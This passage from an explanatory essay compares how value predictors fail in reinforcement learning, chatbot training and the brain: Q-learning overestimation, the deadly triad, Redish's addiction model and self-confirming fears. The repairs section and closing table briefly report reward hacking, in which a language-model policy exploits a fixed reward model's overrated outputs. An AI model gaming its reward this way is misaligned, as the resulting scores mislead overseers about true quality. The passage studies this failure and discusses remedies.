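Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. If their errors are independent, the average in the example drops to 0. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network as its second set, so the errors are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action before picking the best action. With two estimates per action, the average in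 the example becomes −0.125, which is slightly too low.

A brain might avoid this inflation by working like the simple TD critic, which uses the value of whatever situation comes next and never takes a maximum. Most of the dopamine recordings described so far came from animals with no choice to make, so they can't show whether the brain takes a maximum. An experimenter could compare a cue that leads to one uncertain option with a cue that leads to ten options, each exactly as good as that one. An inflated critic would value the second cue more, but animals might also prefer that cue because they like having a choice.

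### Critics whose values run away

In some conditions a critic's values grow without limit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the dangerous combination the "deadly triad". It consists of:

- function approximation, which means that situations share adjustable weights, as they do in a neural network;
- bootstrapping;
- off-policy learning, in which the critic learns from experience that a different policy produced.

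In the classic demonstration, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a Q-learning program's weights grew forever on a problem with six situations that Leemon Baird built in 1995. The program combined bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from a different policy's behavior. According to the survey, any two of these are safe together. The backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded with the first two, using a neural network, and avoided the third by learning from games that its own policy played.

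*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two situations. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there is never any reward, so both true values are 0. Suppose the critic has one weight, w, and outputs w for the first situation and 2w for the second. With a gamma of 0.99, the TD error in the first situation is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w. If w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, one update raises it to 1.49, and ten updates raise it to about 54.

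Experience of the second situation would bring w back down, but each update there shrinks it by only 2 per cent, so it takes 20 to undo one update in the first situation. An animal that lived through the sequence would spend nearly all its time in the second situation, so its critic would avoid this problem, unlike that of a learner that kept replaying the first step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) says the general cause is that an off-policy learner may too rarely update the values it bootstraps from.

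A common fix is a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly and supplies the next prediction. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) uses such copies in algorithms that combine all three ingredients. In the two-situation example, the critic needs more experience of the second situation as well as a slow copy. If the copy stays at 1, w settles at 1.98, but when the copy catches up, w rises to 3.92.

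The brain may have all three ingredients, since its predictors share inputs, dopamine recordings suggest bootstrapping, and animals can replay memories out of proportion to how often the events occurred. Neurons can't fire without limit, so a runaway value would appear as a very strong response to a cue that had never led to anything good. Jeong's mice still had a dopamine response to a tone after extinction, but this is not a clear case of a runaway value, because the tone had once come before sugar water.

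### Critics in language models

The critics used to train chatbots take no maximum over actions, and many no longer bootstrap, so they mostly fail in other ways. Li and colleagues found that a critic's estimates flattened within answers and sometimes even moved in the opposite direction from the real chance of success. The same flattening occurred in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a program must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. As they enlarged the lake but kept the training the same, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate.

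A critic's estimates can also become outdated because, as *TPPO* (2026) notes, the correct values change whenever the policy does. If training raises the real chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 and the critic still outputs 0.3, an average set of answers looks 0.3 better than expected. A young animal improving at hunting would have the same problem.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to making a network produce a number in one step. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate.

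### A drug that learning cannot cancel

The best-known application of critic failure to people is a model of addiction. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine chemically, no matter how well the brain predicted them. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish asked what happens if dopamine carries the TD error and a drug adds an amount, D, to that error.

For a single situation just before the drug, without discounting, Redish's rule is:

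error = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

R is the drug's ordinary reward and V is the value of the situation. The second part of Redish's rule keeps the error from falling below D, so V never stops rising. If the drug only added D to the usual error, V would settle at R + D and learning would stop, just as it would for a slightly larger reward.

In one of his simulations, R was 1 and D was 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.5, V passes 1 on the sixth use. Each later use adds 0.0125, so V reaches 2 after 86 uses and 3 after 166. With a natural reward of 1, V would level off at 1. The model therefore predicts that experienced users will give up more for the drug and respond less to its price.

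Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow forever, because the body compensates for drugs. He also ran simulations in which each use made dopamine 1 per cent less effective, and the values stayed finite. In the example above, the growth after the sixth use would total about 1.2.

In the model, a drug always leaves an error of at least D, so an animal should learn about a second cue even if the first already predicts the drug. In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats with cocaine and found normal blocking, meaning that the first cue reduced learning about the second.

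Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to quiet the dopamine cells, whereas nicotine strengthens their bursts, which are supposed to carry the error. Of their 134 rats, some received food or nicotine with a light or tone for ten days, then with both cues together for four days. Comparison rats had received the first cue separately from the food or nicotine, so that cue could not block the second.

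The rats could then press one lever that turned on the second cue or another that did nothing. With food, rats whose first cue had predicted the reward made 59 per cent of their presses on the working lever, against 69 per cent for the comparison rats, so the first cue had blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking.

This only weakly supports Redish. Neither nicotine group pressed the working lever clearly more than half the time, so the rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

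Redish emphasises the result from the rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, compared with 50 per cent among the lowest responders. Rats trained with food showed no such gap, which makes it less likely that the high responders would press for any cue. Redish argues that the model may describe the minority of animals that become addicted, but there were only seven high responders.

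Other tests are mixed:

- Dopamine rises both at a cue for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, as the model predicts. But Redish reports that the two surges occur in different places, the first in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the second in the shell. *Disordered gambling* calls the evidence from people more equivocal.
- Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have kept gaining value. Redish concedes that the results did not fit.
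- Rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, but most choose saccharin when they can have either. A single runaway value for cocaine would not explain both.
- *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that punishment does discourage animals early in drug use. In Redish's rule an immediate punishment can't make the error negative, so it should never do so.

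The failure Redish described can happen in any predictor that receives its error from another circuit, even one that doesn't bootstrap, if learning can't reduce that error. Ozawa's team saw something very similar when they silenced the feedback pathway in rats, which produced extra fear learning. That result is stronger evidence for a persistent error than any of the blocking experiments with drugs, and it comes from a circuit that may well learn from labels.

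### Fears that confirm themselves

Byrnes's loop can go wrong without any drug or false label, because during deferral the predictor's own output serves as its teaching signal.

Suppose someone is afraid in a harmless place and nothing around them changes. Let V be the predictor's output and g the fraction of it that comes back as the teaching signal. With no other evidence of danger:

error = gV − V = −(1 − g)V

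If g is 1, the error is 0 and the fear lasts until an override comes, but if g is below 1, the fear fades. Discounting makes it fade by setting g equal to gamma. A brainstem that never defers completely also makes it fade. If the brainstem gives a weight of 0.001 to its own signal that all is well, g is 0.999. With a learning rate of 0.1 and steps of 0.3 seconds, the fear then halves about every 35 minutes.

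If g is above 1, the fear grows. This could happen if the brainstem treated a racing heart as further evidence of danger. With a g of 1.1, the fear would double in about 21 seconds, which would look something like a panic attack, though this is speculation.

A self-confirming fear therefore needs a g very close to 1 and a context that stays the same. David Burns's ten minutes of terror on the ladder meet these conditions, but most lasting fears do not, because people with phobias usually get away as fast as they can. When someone climbs down from a ladder, the context changes and the predictor's output drops, say from 1 to 0. In Byrnes's loop, the later output becomes the target for the earlier moment. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single escape should therefore halve the fear of being on the ladder. Yet people can flee from spiders or heights for years and stay afraid.

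Byrnes could reply that learning pauses at the moment of escape, or that the thought of escaping is itself a new context, so the correction doesn't reach the old one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule offers another explanation if the escape counts as a cue. Suppose the ladder starts with a strength of 1 and the escape with 0. No harm comes, so both strengths fall together until the ladder is at 0.5 and the escape is at −0.5, as if the escape had prevented the harm. Their sum is now 0, so there is no error and learning stops. Half the fear of the ladder remains as long as the person always escapes.

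This explanation works for a predictor trained on labels and doesn't require a loop. Complete avoidance is even less informative, because under every account the fear has little chance to change if the person never meets a spider.

A long, uninterrupted exposure would be a better test, because fear should drop suddenly under Byrnes's loop without discounting, but decline from the start under either discounting or a continuous label of "no harm". The experimenter would need to examine each person's heart rate separately, because averaging sudden drops that happen at different times would produce a smooth decline.

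### Repairs

If the labels are wrong, the predictor needs better ones, because more training on the old labels only entrenches the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends checking a trained policy against human judgments that were not used in its training, since the reward model's mistakes can't be detected from its own scores.

If a critic inflates accurate rewards, improving the rewards won't fix it. The possible fixes are paired estimates, targets that change more slowly, or more learning from real outcomes. A self-confirming fear has to be overridden while the person is still in the feared situation. In Redish's model, more experience of a drug only increases its value, but a large enough alternative reward can still be chosen over it. Redish therefore suggests that vouchers for staying off drugs should work best early, before the drug's value has grown.

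| Failure | Which account predicts it | What researchers have observed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor learns false labels | Reward model, and any critic given the same false rewards | Rats feared a smell paired with brain stimulation | Better labels |
| The policy exploits overrated outputs | Reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes | True scores rose and then fell in language models | Fresh labels on new outputs, or stopping early |
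| Values become too high | Critic that takes a maximum over noisy estimates | Inflation in Q-learning programs | Paired critics |
| Values grow without limit | Critic with all three parts of the deadly triad | Runaway weights in small test problems | Slower targets and more experience of later situations |
| Estimates are flat or out of date | Critic trained on final results while the policy changes | Flat estimates in language models and FrozenLake | Fewer, well-spaced training points and faster critic updates |
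| An error persists however much the predictor learns | Any predictor that receives its error from outside | Normal blocking with cocaine, weak contrary evidence with nicotine, and extra fear learning in rats with a silenced feedback pathway | Removing the source of the error |
| A reaction confirms itself | Byrnes's loop, with g close to 1 and a constant context | One man's recollection of a ladder | An override during exposure |
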